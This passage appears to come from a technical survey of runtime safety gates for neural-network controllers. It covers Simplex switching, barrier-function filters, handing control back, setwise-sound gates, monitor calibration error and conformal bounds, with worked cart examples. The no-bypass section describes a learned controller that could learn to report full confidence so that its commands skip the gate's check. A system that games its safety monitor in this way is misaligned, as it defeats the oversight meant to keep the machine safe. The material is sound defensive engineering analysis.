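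They then used twelve periods for a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a human operator. In a small sample of three runs on an urban test track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the gate intervened about once per run, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track.

Looking further ahead also reduces performance. If the cart's gate had to allow for 15 periods of full acceleration, it would hand over about 34 metres from the wall. Hobbs and colleagues describe the more common approach of shrinking the recoverable set by a buffer. They recommend a fallback that also steers the system back out of the buffer, so that a disturbance outside the model does not leave the system stuck there.

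### Filters that adjust the command

A switch either passes the network's command or discards it. A filter looks for the closest command that is still safe, usually with a control barrier function *h*, which the previous section introduced as a way to build a fallback. The method needs a plant whose rate of change is linear in the command, d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*. With *α* as defined in that section, a command counts as safe if

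∇*h*(*x*) · (*F*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*. If the network proposes *û*, the filter solves the following problem in every control period:

minimise ‖*u* − *û*‖² over all available commands *u* that satisfy the inequality.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in *u*. If *û* satisfies the inequality, the solution is *û*, so the filter changes nothing.

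For the cart, take *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance that would remain after a full stop, and *α*(*h*) = 5*h*. An acceleration *u* changes *h* at the rate −*v* − *vu*/5, so the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ 25*h*/*v* − 5.

Suppose the network keeps commanding full acceleration while the cart is moving at 10 metres per second. At 12.8 metres from the wall, *h* is 2.8 and the filter limits acceleration to 2 metres per second squared, so the command still passes unchanged. At 12 metres the filter holds the cart at constant speed. At 11 metres it commands 2.5 metres per second squared of braking, and at 10 metres it commands full braking. The switch would have passed full acceleration until 11.4 metres and then braked as hard as possible. The filter therefore intervenes earlier but more gently, as Hobbs and colleagues also found when they simulated both methods on a similar wall problem.

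A steeper *α* lets the network keep control for longer. With *α*(*h*) = 10*h*, the filter passes full acceleration until 11.4 metres remain. But the filter checks the inequality at a single instant, and the cart then follows the command for a tenth of a second. By then it would have 10.39 metres left and need 10.40 to stop. A filter that runs in discrete steps therefore needs an extra margin.

The distance to the wall cannot serve as *h* because its rate of change, −*v*, does not contain the commanded acceleration, so the inequality would not restrict the choice of acceleration. A valid *h* always leaves at least one safe command, so in theory a filter needs no separate fallback. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having one in case the solver finds no solution.

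Hobbs and colleagues describe the output of filters as smooth, without the rapid back-and-forth that switches can produce. Jäger and colleagues warn that near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations in the state can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, because the output is smooth in the equations but a real filter works from noisy measurements. Jäger and colleagues add that when the plant is not linear in the command, the optimization becomes much harder and may not finish within the control period.

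Another way to soften the handover is to mix the two commands, with more weight on the fallback as the system gets closer to danger. This is hard to verify because the two commands can cancel out. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average of the two commands goes straight into it.

### Giving control back

The simplest rule for ending an intervention returns control as soon as the network's command passes the check again. This can cause rapid switching back and forth, called chattering. Suppose the cart is 11.4 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and the network commands full acceleration. The gate blocks the command, and the cart brakes for one period. The cart is then moving at 9.5 metres per second with 10.42 metres left. Accelerating fully for one period and then braking to a stop would take only 10.37 metres, so the gate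 returns control to the network, which accelerates. One period later the fallback has to brake again. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interrupted on-board equipment and uncomfortable passengers among the consequences of chattering.

One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback keeps control. With a dwell time of one second, the fallback would slow the cart to 5 metres per second before the network could take over again. A fixed dwell time is easy to implement, but it may be longer or shorter than the system needs to recover.

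Hysteresis uses the state instead, with a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. For instance, the gate could return control only when the cart has twice the spare distance that one period of full acceleration would use up. Under this rule, the cart would brake for 1.1 seconds and slow to 4.5 metres per second. Jäger and colleagues return control once the robot is well inside the small ellipse they certified around zero error. They tried three thresholds and found no systematic effect on how closely the robot followed its path.

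Other systems return control only after an event. The F-16's collision avoidance system ends its recovery once the aircraft will clear the terrain, and some designs require a human operator to return control.

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the traditional Simplex architecture stays in control forever once it has taken over. Their Neural Simplex Architecture adds a condition for reverse switching, which is the return from the fallback to the neural controller. They propose two versions:

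- The gate simulates the plant under the neural controller for the next *T* steps and returns control if it would not have to intervene in that time. In the cart example, this would prevent the return at 9.5 metres per second, because the simulation would show another intervention one period later.
- The gate returns control when the state is more than a distance *ε* from the nearest state in which it would intervene. This needs no simulation of the network's future commands.

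The inverted pendulum and artificial pancreas experiments used simulation, and the experiment with a rover driving through obstacles used distance. The results did not depend much on the exact values of *T* or *ε*. Neither version affects the safety proof, as long as the gate also checks every command after the return, starting with the first.

The architecture also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network continues to compute commands, but they go only to a simulation that predicts their effect one step ahead. Commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty. This retraining is meant to reduce the number of interventions needed once the network is back in control. As in any Simplex design, changing the network does not affect the safety proof.

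Phan and colleagues tested the value of these penalties separately by training networks for the pendulum with two learning algorithms. Some networks learned from runs in which the fallback's command replaced each unrecoverable one. After a million training steps, they still output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that were penalized for such commands output none. The first group probably kept producing them because its bad commands had no consequences during training.

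### CALF-Wrapper

Some guarantees concern reaching a goal instead of avoiding danger. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts with a fallback that reliably but inefficiently brings the system to a set of goal states and keeps it there. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, adds a learned controller to improve performance without losing this property. CALF-Wrapper needs no model of the plant at runtime.

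The wrapper uses the learned controller's critic, a network that estimates how much reward the controller will collect from a given state. It stores a reference value, which at the start is the critic's estimate for the initial state. In every control period it then does the following:

1. If the system is in the goal set, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference value by at least a fixed amount *ν*, the learned controller acts and the estimate becomes the new reference value.
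3. If the estimate has not risen enough, the learned controller still acts with a small probability *ρ*ₜ, and the fallback acts in all other cases.

The proof relies on the learned controller acting only a finite number of times. The designer caps the critic's output, so it can rise by *ν* only a limited number of times. The probabilities *ρ*ₜ must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, so random selections also eventually stop with probability one. After that, only the fallback acts. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − *ε* from every starting state, the combined controller does too.

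For example, let the critic start at −50 with a cap of 0, and let *ν* = 1 and *ρ*ₜ = 0.99ᵗ. The critic's estimate can then trigger the learned controller at most 50 times, and random selection adds at most 100 commands on average. At ten commands a second, the learned controller is in control for at most 15 seconds on average, however long the run lasts. A designer can choose probabilities that shrink more slowly, but as Malaniya and colleagues note, the wrapper may then behave almost exactly like the learned controller for the whole of a finite run. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but it does little to constrain behavior during that run.

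In reported simulations of four tasks, including a pendulum and an underwater vehicle, the wrapper could perform well and still reach the goal as reliably as the tests could measure. However, it does not check any safety constraint. The theorem assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, including any that the learned controller reaches by mistake. The cart has no such fallback, because nothing can undo a collision with the wall, so it would still need a gate that checks whether the fallback can still recover.

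### Controllers that try again

A classical Simplex gate examines one command per control period, but many newer controllers propose several. A planner based on a language model may submit another plan when the gate rejects the first, and a sampling-based optimizer may generate dozens of candidates and use whichever passes. An unreviewed draft, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), shows that multiple proposals can undermine a gate that tests each one separately.

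Suppose that the gate's test is statistical and wrongly admits a bad proposal with probability *α* = 0.05. The controller proposes ten paths around an obstacle, all of them too close, and measurement noise affects each test independently. The probability that the gate refuses all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. So with probability 0.40 the gate admits at least one bad path, and the controller takes it. For *k* proposals the probability is

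1 − (1 − *α*)ᵏ,

which reaches 0.92 after 50 tries. The controller does not have to be malicious for this to happen. It only has to keep trying.

The tests may also depend on one another. If the same error affects all of them equally, they all fail together and the probability stays at 0.05. At the other extreme, the errors never coincide and their probabilities simply add up. Without any assumption about dependence, the worst case is therefore

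min(1, *kα*),

which is 0.50 for ten proposals and 1 for twenty. A designer who limits the controller to ten proposals can restore the original 5% by testing each one at 0.5%, but a stricter test also refuses more good proposals. This remedy does not work if the number of tries is unlimited.

### Why the whole admitted set must be viable

Wan and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds for every possible controller, including one that retries, changes during the run or tries to get bad commands through. They describe the gate by the set *Â* of commands it would admit in the current period. A command is viable in the true state *x* if the fallback still works afterwards, and *A*(*x*) is the set of all such commands. The gate fails if *Â* contains any command outside *A*(*x*), whether or not the controller proposes it. A gate is setwise sound at level *ᾱ* if the probability of this failure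 is at most *ᾱ*.

Their theorem states that the worst-case probability of carrying out a nonviable proposal, over all controllers, is exactly the probability that the gate fails in this sense. The proof is short:

1. A proposal reaches the actuators only if it is in *Â*. If the machine carries out a nonviable proposal, *Â* must therefore contain a nonviable command, so the gate has failed. For any controller, the probability of carrying out a nonviable proposal is at most the probability of gate failure.
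2. Now imagine a controller that knows both the true state and *Â*. Whenever *Â* contains a nonviable command, it proposes that command, and the gate admits it. At all other times it proposes some fixed command. If that command is in *Â*, it is viable, and if not, the fallback acts. This controller gets a nonviable command through exactly when the gate fails.
3. No controller can do worse than the probability of gate failure, and one controller reaches it. A bound *ᾱ* therefore holds for every controller if and only if the gate is setwise sound at level *ᾱ*.

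When there are infinitely many possible commands, the proof also needs a technical condition to ensure that the imagined controller's choice is well defined.

The theorem explains the problem with the ten paths. The 5% error rate applied to each path separately, but the controller could choose any of them, so the relevant number was the 40% chance that the admitted set contained a bad path.

No real controller knows the true state, so the risk with a particular network may be far below the worst case. Designers who accept a guarantee for one fixed controller can use this, but they have to repeat the analysis after every retraining. Wan and colleagues also stress that their result does not show that safety itself requires setwise soundness. For example, an aircraft may enter a state from which its fixed recovery manoeuvre fails and still escape by turning another way.

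A gate can achieve setwise soundness by computing the admitted set from the measurements before it checks any proposal, admitting only commands that are viable in every state the measurements leave possible. Suppose the cart, with the measurement errors given earlier and no delay, reads a speed of 10 metres per second and a distance of 12 metres. In the worst case it is moving at 10.3 metres per second with 11.8 metres left. The gate admits every acceleration up to about 0.76 metres per second squared, the highest that is still safe in that case. The remaining risk is that the true state lies outside the assumed error limits, and this risk does not grow with the number of commands the network proposes. A barrier function filter works in the same way if it has the exact state, because its inequality defines the whole set of admitted commands at once.

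### The no-bypass condition

The first step of the proof requires that proposals reach the actuators only through the gate, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass condition. Suppose a software fault lets the controller write directly to the motor in 1% of control periods. If it sends nonviable commands in half of those, the machine carries out a nonviable command in at least 0.5% of all periods, however good the gate is. The proof therefore depends on separating the controller from the actuators, as in the hypervisor design described earlier. The theorem also assumes a single gate. With separate gates for steering and braking, for instance, designers would have to recalculate the error probabilities.

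The gate's own rule can also include a bypass. To avoid unnecessary interventions, a designer might let the gate skip its check when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reports full confidence could then get any command through, so no bound below 1 would hold for all controllers. A network could learn to do this without anyone intending it if training penalises it for commands that the gate refuses, as in the Neural Simplex Architecture, because reporting high confidence would avoid the penalty.

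The gate can safely use information from the learned controller if that information can only shrink the set of commands it admits. For example, the gate may hand over earlier when the controller's reported confidence is low, or admit only commands that both its own calculation and the controller support. CALF-Wrapper gives the controller more freedom when the controller's own critic indicates progress, but the cap limits how often this can happen, even if the critic is completely wrong. This limit is enough for a guarantee about eventually reaching a goal, but it would not be enough for a safety constraint, which a single bad command can violate.

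## Calibration error and what it must bound

The gates described so far rely on hard limits on measurement error, which camera-based estimates rarely have. A neural network that estimates the cart's distance to the wall from images may almost always be accurate to within a few centimetres but occasionally be wrong by metres. In such cases, designers often use a monitor that reports a probability of safety, and the gate admits a command when that probability is high enough. The monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often commands turn out to be safe. For example, 99% of the commands it rates at 0.99 should be safe.

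For a gate, "safe" should mean that the command is viable, meaning that the fallback will still work afterwards. Many published monitors predict something easier to measure, such as whether a car will still be on the track a few seconds later. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction of this kind is not enough for a gate, because the car may still be on the track but going too fast for the next bend.

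### Three measures of calibration error

Let *M* be the probability of safety that the monitor reports. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, measure its error in three ways:

- Expected calibration error: ECE = E[ |P(safe | *M*) − *M*| ]
- Maximum calibration error: MCE = max over *p* of |P(safe | *M* = *p*) − *p*|
- Conservative calibration error: CCE = max over *p* of (*p* − P(safe | *M* = *p*))

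Suppose a monitor reports a 0.80 chance of safety in half of all cases, where the true chance is 0.90, and 0.95 in the other half, where the true chance is 0.93. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.02, so the expected error is 0.06 and the maximum error is 0.10. The conservative error is only 0.02, because it leaves out the cases in which the monitor understates the chance of safety. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced this measure for safety-critical systems, where missed alarms are unsafe but false alarms are not. If the conservative error is zero or negative, the monitor never overstates the chance of safety.

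The expected error is the most common of the three in machine learning, but it is the wrong one for a gate. Suppose a monitor reports a 0.999 chance of safety in 1% of cases, perhaps wherever the floor reflects the lights, but the true chance there is 0.5. In all other cases it reports other values, which are exact. Its expected error is only 0.01 × 0.499, or about 0.005, but its maximum and conservative errors are both about 0.5. A gate that admits commands rated 0.999 or higher will admit all of the misjudged ones, half of which are dangerous.

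Even a measured maximum error can hide this. Nobody can observe P(safe | *M* = *p*) for a single value *p*, because each case is either safe or not. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore sort the reports into ten bins of width 0.1 and compare the average report in each bin with the share of cases that were safe. If the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds half of all cases, the misjudged 1% of cases makes up 2% of that bin. Averaging over the bin would then give a measured maximum error of 0.01 instead of 0.5.

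### What a bound on the error buys

Suppose that the gate admits a command only if *M* ≥ 1 − *ε*, and that the monitor's conservative error is at most *e*. For every reported value *p* that passes the gate,

P(safe | *M* = *p*) ≥ *p* − *e* ≥ 1 − *ε* − *e*.

This holds for each admitted value, so it also holds for any mixture of them. Therefore

P(danger | admitted) ≤ *ε* + *e*.

With *ε* = 0.001 and *e* = 0.01, at most 1.1% of admitted commands are dangerous. Tightening the threshold to *ε* = 0.0001 only reduces this to 1.01%, because nearly all of the remainder comes from calibration error. A strict threshold therefore achieves little without an equally small bound on *e*. That bound only has to hold for reports that pass the gate, so the monitor may be badly wrong about commands that it rates at 0.6.

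The expected error also gives a bound, but a weaker one:

P(danger | admitted) ≤ *ε* + ECE / P(admitted).

For the monitor that misjudges reflective floors, with *ε* = 0.001, this is about 0.7% if the gate admits 90% of commands and 25% if it admits only 2%. The 25% figure is accurate if the misjudged cases make up half of what the gate admits. A low expected error is therefore least informative for the most selective gates.

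Both bounds apply to a single decision; the next section covers how risk builds up over a run. They also assume that admitted commands come from the same distribution as those used to measure the error. A controller that submits ten proposals and executes the highest-rated one will tend to pick proposals that the monitor overrates. The designer would then have to measure calibration on proposals selected this way, or use the setwise gate described in the previous section.

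### Calibration is not enough

If 99% of all commands are safe, a monitor that always reports 0.99 is perfectly calibrated. All three errors are zero, but the monitor gives no information about which commands are safe. A gate with a threshold of 0.99 admits every command, including the dangerous 1%, and one with a threshold of 0.995 admits none. A monitor that always reports zero is also conservative, but it leaves the fallback in control all the time.

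Ruchkin and colleagues point out that a monitor could "cheat" in this way, so they also measure how well it separates safe cases from unsafe ones. A common measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for the constant monitor.

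Separation matters to a gate only through the order in which the monitor ranks the cases. Recalibrating the monitor's reports with any increasing function changes the numbers but not the order, so a gate that admits the top 40% of commands admits the same ones before and after. With calibrated reports, the designer can tell how dangerous that top 40% is.

In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied how much the choice of monitor matters for such a gate. They trained a network to recognise what a person was doing, using three datasets of camera and wearable-sensor recordings. The robot would act on the network's answer if the network's uncertainty was below a threshold and otherwise leave the decision to a fallback. They compared seven uncertainty scores. Four came directly from the network's output probabilities, while others required 30 randomised passes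 through the network or three separately trained networks.

On the most closely examined dataset, the network was right 63.5% of the time. When the thresholds were set so that the robot acted equally often under each score, the scores led to the same decision in at least about 98% of cases. Setting the threshold so that the robot acted only on the most confident 10% of answers reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, whereas replacing one simple score with another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

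In a simulation of a robot choosing between left, straight and right to get through a passage, letting the robot act on its own more often raised the collision rate from 7% to 35%. When the robot acted on its own in 40% of cases, four different scores gave nearly identical collision rates. Replacing a fallback that waits with one that drives straight on also caused substantially more collisions. The simulation assigned recognised activities to the three manoeuvres by an arbitrary rule, so these rates do not describe any real robot.

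The scores were useful only when the network was accurate enough. Below an accuracy of about 33%, 58% or 70%, depending on the dataset, they ranked errors weakly and inconsistently between training runs. They also failed to detect kinds of activity missing from the training data. Even above those levels, a good ranking may not be enough for safety, because one in five of the most confident tenth of answers in the main dataset was wrong.

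Gaus and colleagues choose the threshold by minimising an expected cost,

*J* = *C*(error) × (share of cases acted on and wrong) + *C*(deferral) × (share of cases deferred).

If the robot's probabilities are calibrated, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is below *C*(deferral)/*C*(error), where *C* measures how bad each outcome is. If an error is twenty times as bad as a deferral, the robot should act only when that chance is below 5%. The formula treats *C*(deferral) as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the fallback itself fails.

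### A monitor computed from a model

A designer can try to make a monitor conservative by construction. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) do most of the computation before the machine runs. They divide the state space into small boxes. For each box and command, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the lowest probability, over everything the model leaves open, that the system stays safe for the next *T* steps, and they store the results in a table. At run time, a state estimator gives the probability that the system is in each box, and the monitor averages the table entries, weighted by these probabilities. If the system is in a box rated 0.99 with probability 0.9 and in a box rated 0.5 with probability 0.1, the monitor reports 0.941.

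They prove that the resulting monitor is conservative if the model never overestimates the chance of safety and the state estimator is calibrated. They also assume that, once the true state is known, the monitor's output gives no further information about safety.

They tested the method on two simulated water tanks that drain steadily and share one supply, with noisy level sensors that sometimes fail completely. The model checker took about 24 hours on a large server to fill in the 51,005 table entries. In 500 test runs, 74 of which ended with a tank empty or overflowing, the monitor had an expected error of 0.0025. A version that used only the estimator's best guess of the water level, without its uncertainty, had an error of 0.016.

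The theorem's first condition remains unproved for these tanks. The boxes cover every movement of the water that the equations allow, but the sensor errors in the model come from 100 simulated trials, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that this part is conservative. They report an overconfidence of 0.0009, averaged over bins, but the gate derivation needs the largest overconfidence among the reports the gate admits.

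### Confidence composition

Proofs about a controller hold only under assumptions about the starting state, the machine's dynamics and its sensors. Once the machine is running, nobody knows for certain whether these are true. Ruchkin and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions and using the result as an estimate of safety. Their framework has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, so that safety follows whenever they all hold.
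2. Build a monitor for each assumption, and calibrate it on recorded data.
3. Combine the reports according to the logic that connects the assumptions. If safety needs both of two assumptions, the simplest rule multiplies the two reports.

Separate monitors are easier to build than one monitor for everything, and different teams can develop them with different data. But the designer then needs to know how errors in the individual monitors affect their combined report.

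Call the assumptions *A*₁ and *A*₂ and their monitors *M*₁ and *M*₂, with maximum calibration errors of at most *e*₁ and *e*₂. For the product *M*₁*M*₂ as an estimate that both assumptions hold, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

ECE ≤ max( 4*e*₁*e*₂, √(Var *M*₁ · Var *M*₂) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂ ).

If both errors are 0.05 and both reports have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14. The proof requires that the two assumptions be independent once the product is known. It also requires that the product add no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's own monitor reports, and that knowing the product not increase the variance of either report.

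Another of their theorems is more useful for a gate. Under the same independence conditions, when the product equals *x* and *x* exceeds both errors, both assumptions hold with probability at least (*x* − *e*₁)(*x* − *e*₂). This is because neither probability can be smaller than their product, so each monitor must have reported at least *x*. If the gate admits at *x* = 0.99 and both errors are 0.01, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.98², or about 0.960.

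In general, if the gate's threshold is 1 − *ε* and each of the two monitors has an error of at most *e*, the danger is at most 2(*ε* + *e*). This simpler bound holds even if the two assumptions are not independent, because the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of the two chances.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the violations share a cause, but the reverse is true for two assumptions that must both hold. If each holds with probability 0.9, independence gives a probability of 0.81 that both hold. If they always fail together, the true probability is 0.9, so the estimate is too cautious. If they never fail together, it is 0.8, so the estimate is slightly too confident.

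The last step extends the error bounds from the assumptions to safety. Safety follows whenever the assumptions hold, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold, and a bound on the conservative error carries over unchanged. The expected error can grow because the system may stay safe after an assumption has failed, in which case the monitor underestimates the probability of safety. The bound on the expected error therefore has extra terms for how often this happens.

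Averaging the two monitors' reports instead of multiplying them works badly in theory. If one monitor reports a probability of 0 that its assumption holds and the other reports 1, the average is 0.5, even though the first report implies that the assumptions cannot both hold. The corresponding bound on the expected error is never below 0.5.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. The first was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill, in this case within 110 steps. One assumption was about the starting position and sensor errors, and the other was about the steepness of the hill. In some runs the hill was steeper than the proof allowed. The second system was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds.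 In about a third of its runs a fin got stuck, which violated the assumption about the vehicle's dynamics.

The table gives the results for predicting safety. AUC measures how well each monitor separated safe from unsafe cases. The last row shows the result for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns from joint data how to combine the two reports.

| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUC |
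|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.83 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped. But with a conservative error of 0.18, up to 18% of admitted commands could be dangerous under the gate derivation, even at the strictest threshold. Logistic regression did better on this measure and was slightly conservative for the car, but no theorem covers it.

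Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this reduced the product's conservative error from 0.184 to −0.08 but raised the expected error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the conservative error hardly changed. One of its monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious in reports above 0.9, the ones a gate acts on. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

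### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the simplest form of the method that corrected the learned recoverable sets earlier. It needs no model of how errors arise. The designer divides the data into a part for training and a part for calibration. For the cart, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Train a network to estimate the distance to the wall from a camera image, and then leave it unchanged.
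2. Take one image from each of *n* new runs, and record by how much the network overestimated the distance in each.
3. Sort these *n* errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an allowed failure probability *α* and take the error at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it *q*.
5. In operation, subtract *q* from every estimated distance before the gate uses it.

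With *n* = 99 and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.2 metres, the probability that the network overestimates the distance in a new image by more than 0.2 metres is at most 5%.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions among all the errors, so the chance that it is among the *k* smallest is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. This holds for any network and any error distribution. If the lighting changes after calibration, however, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee does not apply.

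The 5% is an average over different kinds of images, so the network may exceed the limit in every image with glare and almost never elsewhere. It is also an average over the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. With 99 cases, about one calibration set in ten gives a limit that new images exceed more than 8% of the time.

Very small values of *α* require a lot of data. When *k* is larger than *n*, the list has no *k*th error, so the method gives no finite limit. Avoiding this takes at least 1/*α* − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for *α* = 0.05 and 999 for *α* = 0.001.

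### Bounding the error in each bin

The same idea can bound a monitor's calibration error. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) presents a method for machines that steer by camera images alone, tested on two simulated systems. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) improves the predictors and adds tests on small physical racing cars.

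A calibration error is harder to handle than a distance error because nobody can measure it on a single case. Mao and colleagues therefore work with averages. They sort the validation cases by the reported probability of safety and divide them into bins with equal numbers of cases. For each bin they then do the following:

1. Draw *N* cases at random from the bin, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the gap between the average reported probability and the share of the drawn cases that were actually safe.
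3. Repeat this *M* times, where *M* now stands for the number of repetitions.
4. Sort the *M* gaps and take the one at position ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the bound *c* for that bin.

A new average report that falls into the bin then gets an interval of plus or minus *c*. With *α* = 0.05, at least 95% of newly drawn groups have a gap of at most *c*, by the theorem.

They tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of vertical, and the physical cars, which had to stay in the right-hand lane.

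| System | Share of test errors within the bound | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 96.2% | 0.092 |
| Cart with pole | 96.1% | 0.041 |
| Physical racing car | 98.5% | 0.063 |

The bounds worked as intended on the test data, but Mao and colleagues say that the theorem's guarantee is relative to the binned dataset. The new groups come from the same bin as the old ones, so increasing *M* adds repetitions but no new information about the car. If a bin happens to contain only safe cases, every group drawn from it will too, and the bound will be too small for new drives. The results on separate test data are evidence that this did not happen often, but they are not part of the proof.

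These bounds are still large for a gate. A bound of 0.09 for the highest bin would allow about 9% of admitted cases to be dangerous, and the bound itself may fail. It also applies only to the bin's average, so individual reports can be further off.

Mao and colleagues' results also show that a well-calibrated predictor can still be poor at separating safe cases from unsafe ones. For one network that predicted the simulated racing car's safety 180 frames ahead, recalibration reduced the expected error from 0.139 to 0.009. But when the same type of network had to give a yes-or-no answer, it called 54% of the unsafe cases safe.

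### How many cases a bound needs

A more direct way to bound the error is histogram binning, which replaces each reported probability with the share of safe cases observed in its bin. The remaining error in a bin is the difference between the observed frequency and the true one, and statistical methods can bound it without any knowledge of the monitor. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves such a guarantee for bins fixed in advance, with confidence intervals whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases in the bin. Earlier proofs for bins chosen from the data required separate data for choosing the bins and for measuring the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that the same data can serve both purposes, which makes better use of limited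 data.

For *n* independent cases in a fixed bin, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|observed frequency − true frequency| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

To be within *t* = 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

If ten bins must all meet this limit at once, each needs about 30,000 cases. A limit of 0.001 for a single bin takes 1.84 million cases, because ten times the precision needs a hundred times the data. Fewer bins would need less data, but as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, too few bins make the predictions less informative. Using only one bin produces the constant monitor.

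These counts refer to independent cases. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same case, so a long recording contains far fewer independent cases than images. Ruchkin and colleagues' 3,880 samples for the underwater vehicle came from only 194 runs.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic for a gate because it also covers frequencies near one half, where chance variation is greatest. A designer who has fixed the monitor and the threshold can instead count failures among admitted commands. If the chance of danger is *p*, then *n* independent admitted cases are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, which is why 1,000 collision-free runs of the cart supported a limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure among them raises the number needed from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. This test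 measures the danger given admission directly, so it replaces *ε* + *e*. The designer has to start the test again after changing the threshold or retraining the network.

The three billion failure-free hours needed to test for commercial aviation's limit came from the same rule. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target, flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Testing for that target takes three billion missions without a failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that with 10,000 copies of such a system running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average. If the software handles ten inputs a second, the permitted chance of failure per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

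They also asked whether finding and fixing faults would shorten the test. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

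A thousand computers, each simulating flights a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion ten-hour missions in about three and a half years. This would measure the simulated system's failure rate, which may differ from the real system's because a monitor that judges safety from camera images may fail on real images that the simulator does not reproduce.

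## From one decision to a whole run

The limits in the previous section apply to a single decision. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if it gets one in a thousand wrong, it makes 36 errors an hour on average. A safety guarantee limits the probability *δ* that anything goes wrong in the whole run, and designers have to derive *δ* from the error rate per decision or measure it directly.

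### The union bound

Let *E*ₜ be the event that the monitor makes an error at step *t*, for instance that the cart is closer to the wall than the corrected distance estimate allows. The union bound is

P(at least one error in *T* steps) ≤ Σ P(*E*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

The probability of at least one error in a run is at most the sum of the error probabilities at each step, because a run with one error counts once in the sum and a run with several errors counts several times. If the error probability is at most *α* at every step, the sum over *T* steps is at most *Tα*. With *α* = 0.001 and *T* = 36,000, that limit is 36, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the limit to 1% an hour, the designer needs *α* = 0.01/36,000, or about 2.8 in 10 million.

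Such a small number is hard to establish. Split conformal prediction would need about 3.6 million calibration cases to give a finite limit at this level. Testing by counting failures would require about 10.8 million independent decisions without an error. At ten decisions per second, that many decisions would take 300 hours of driving, but decisions a tenth of a second apart are not independent, so the test would need to run longer.

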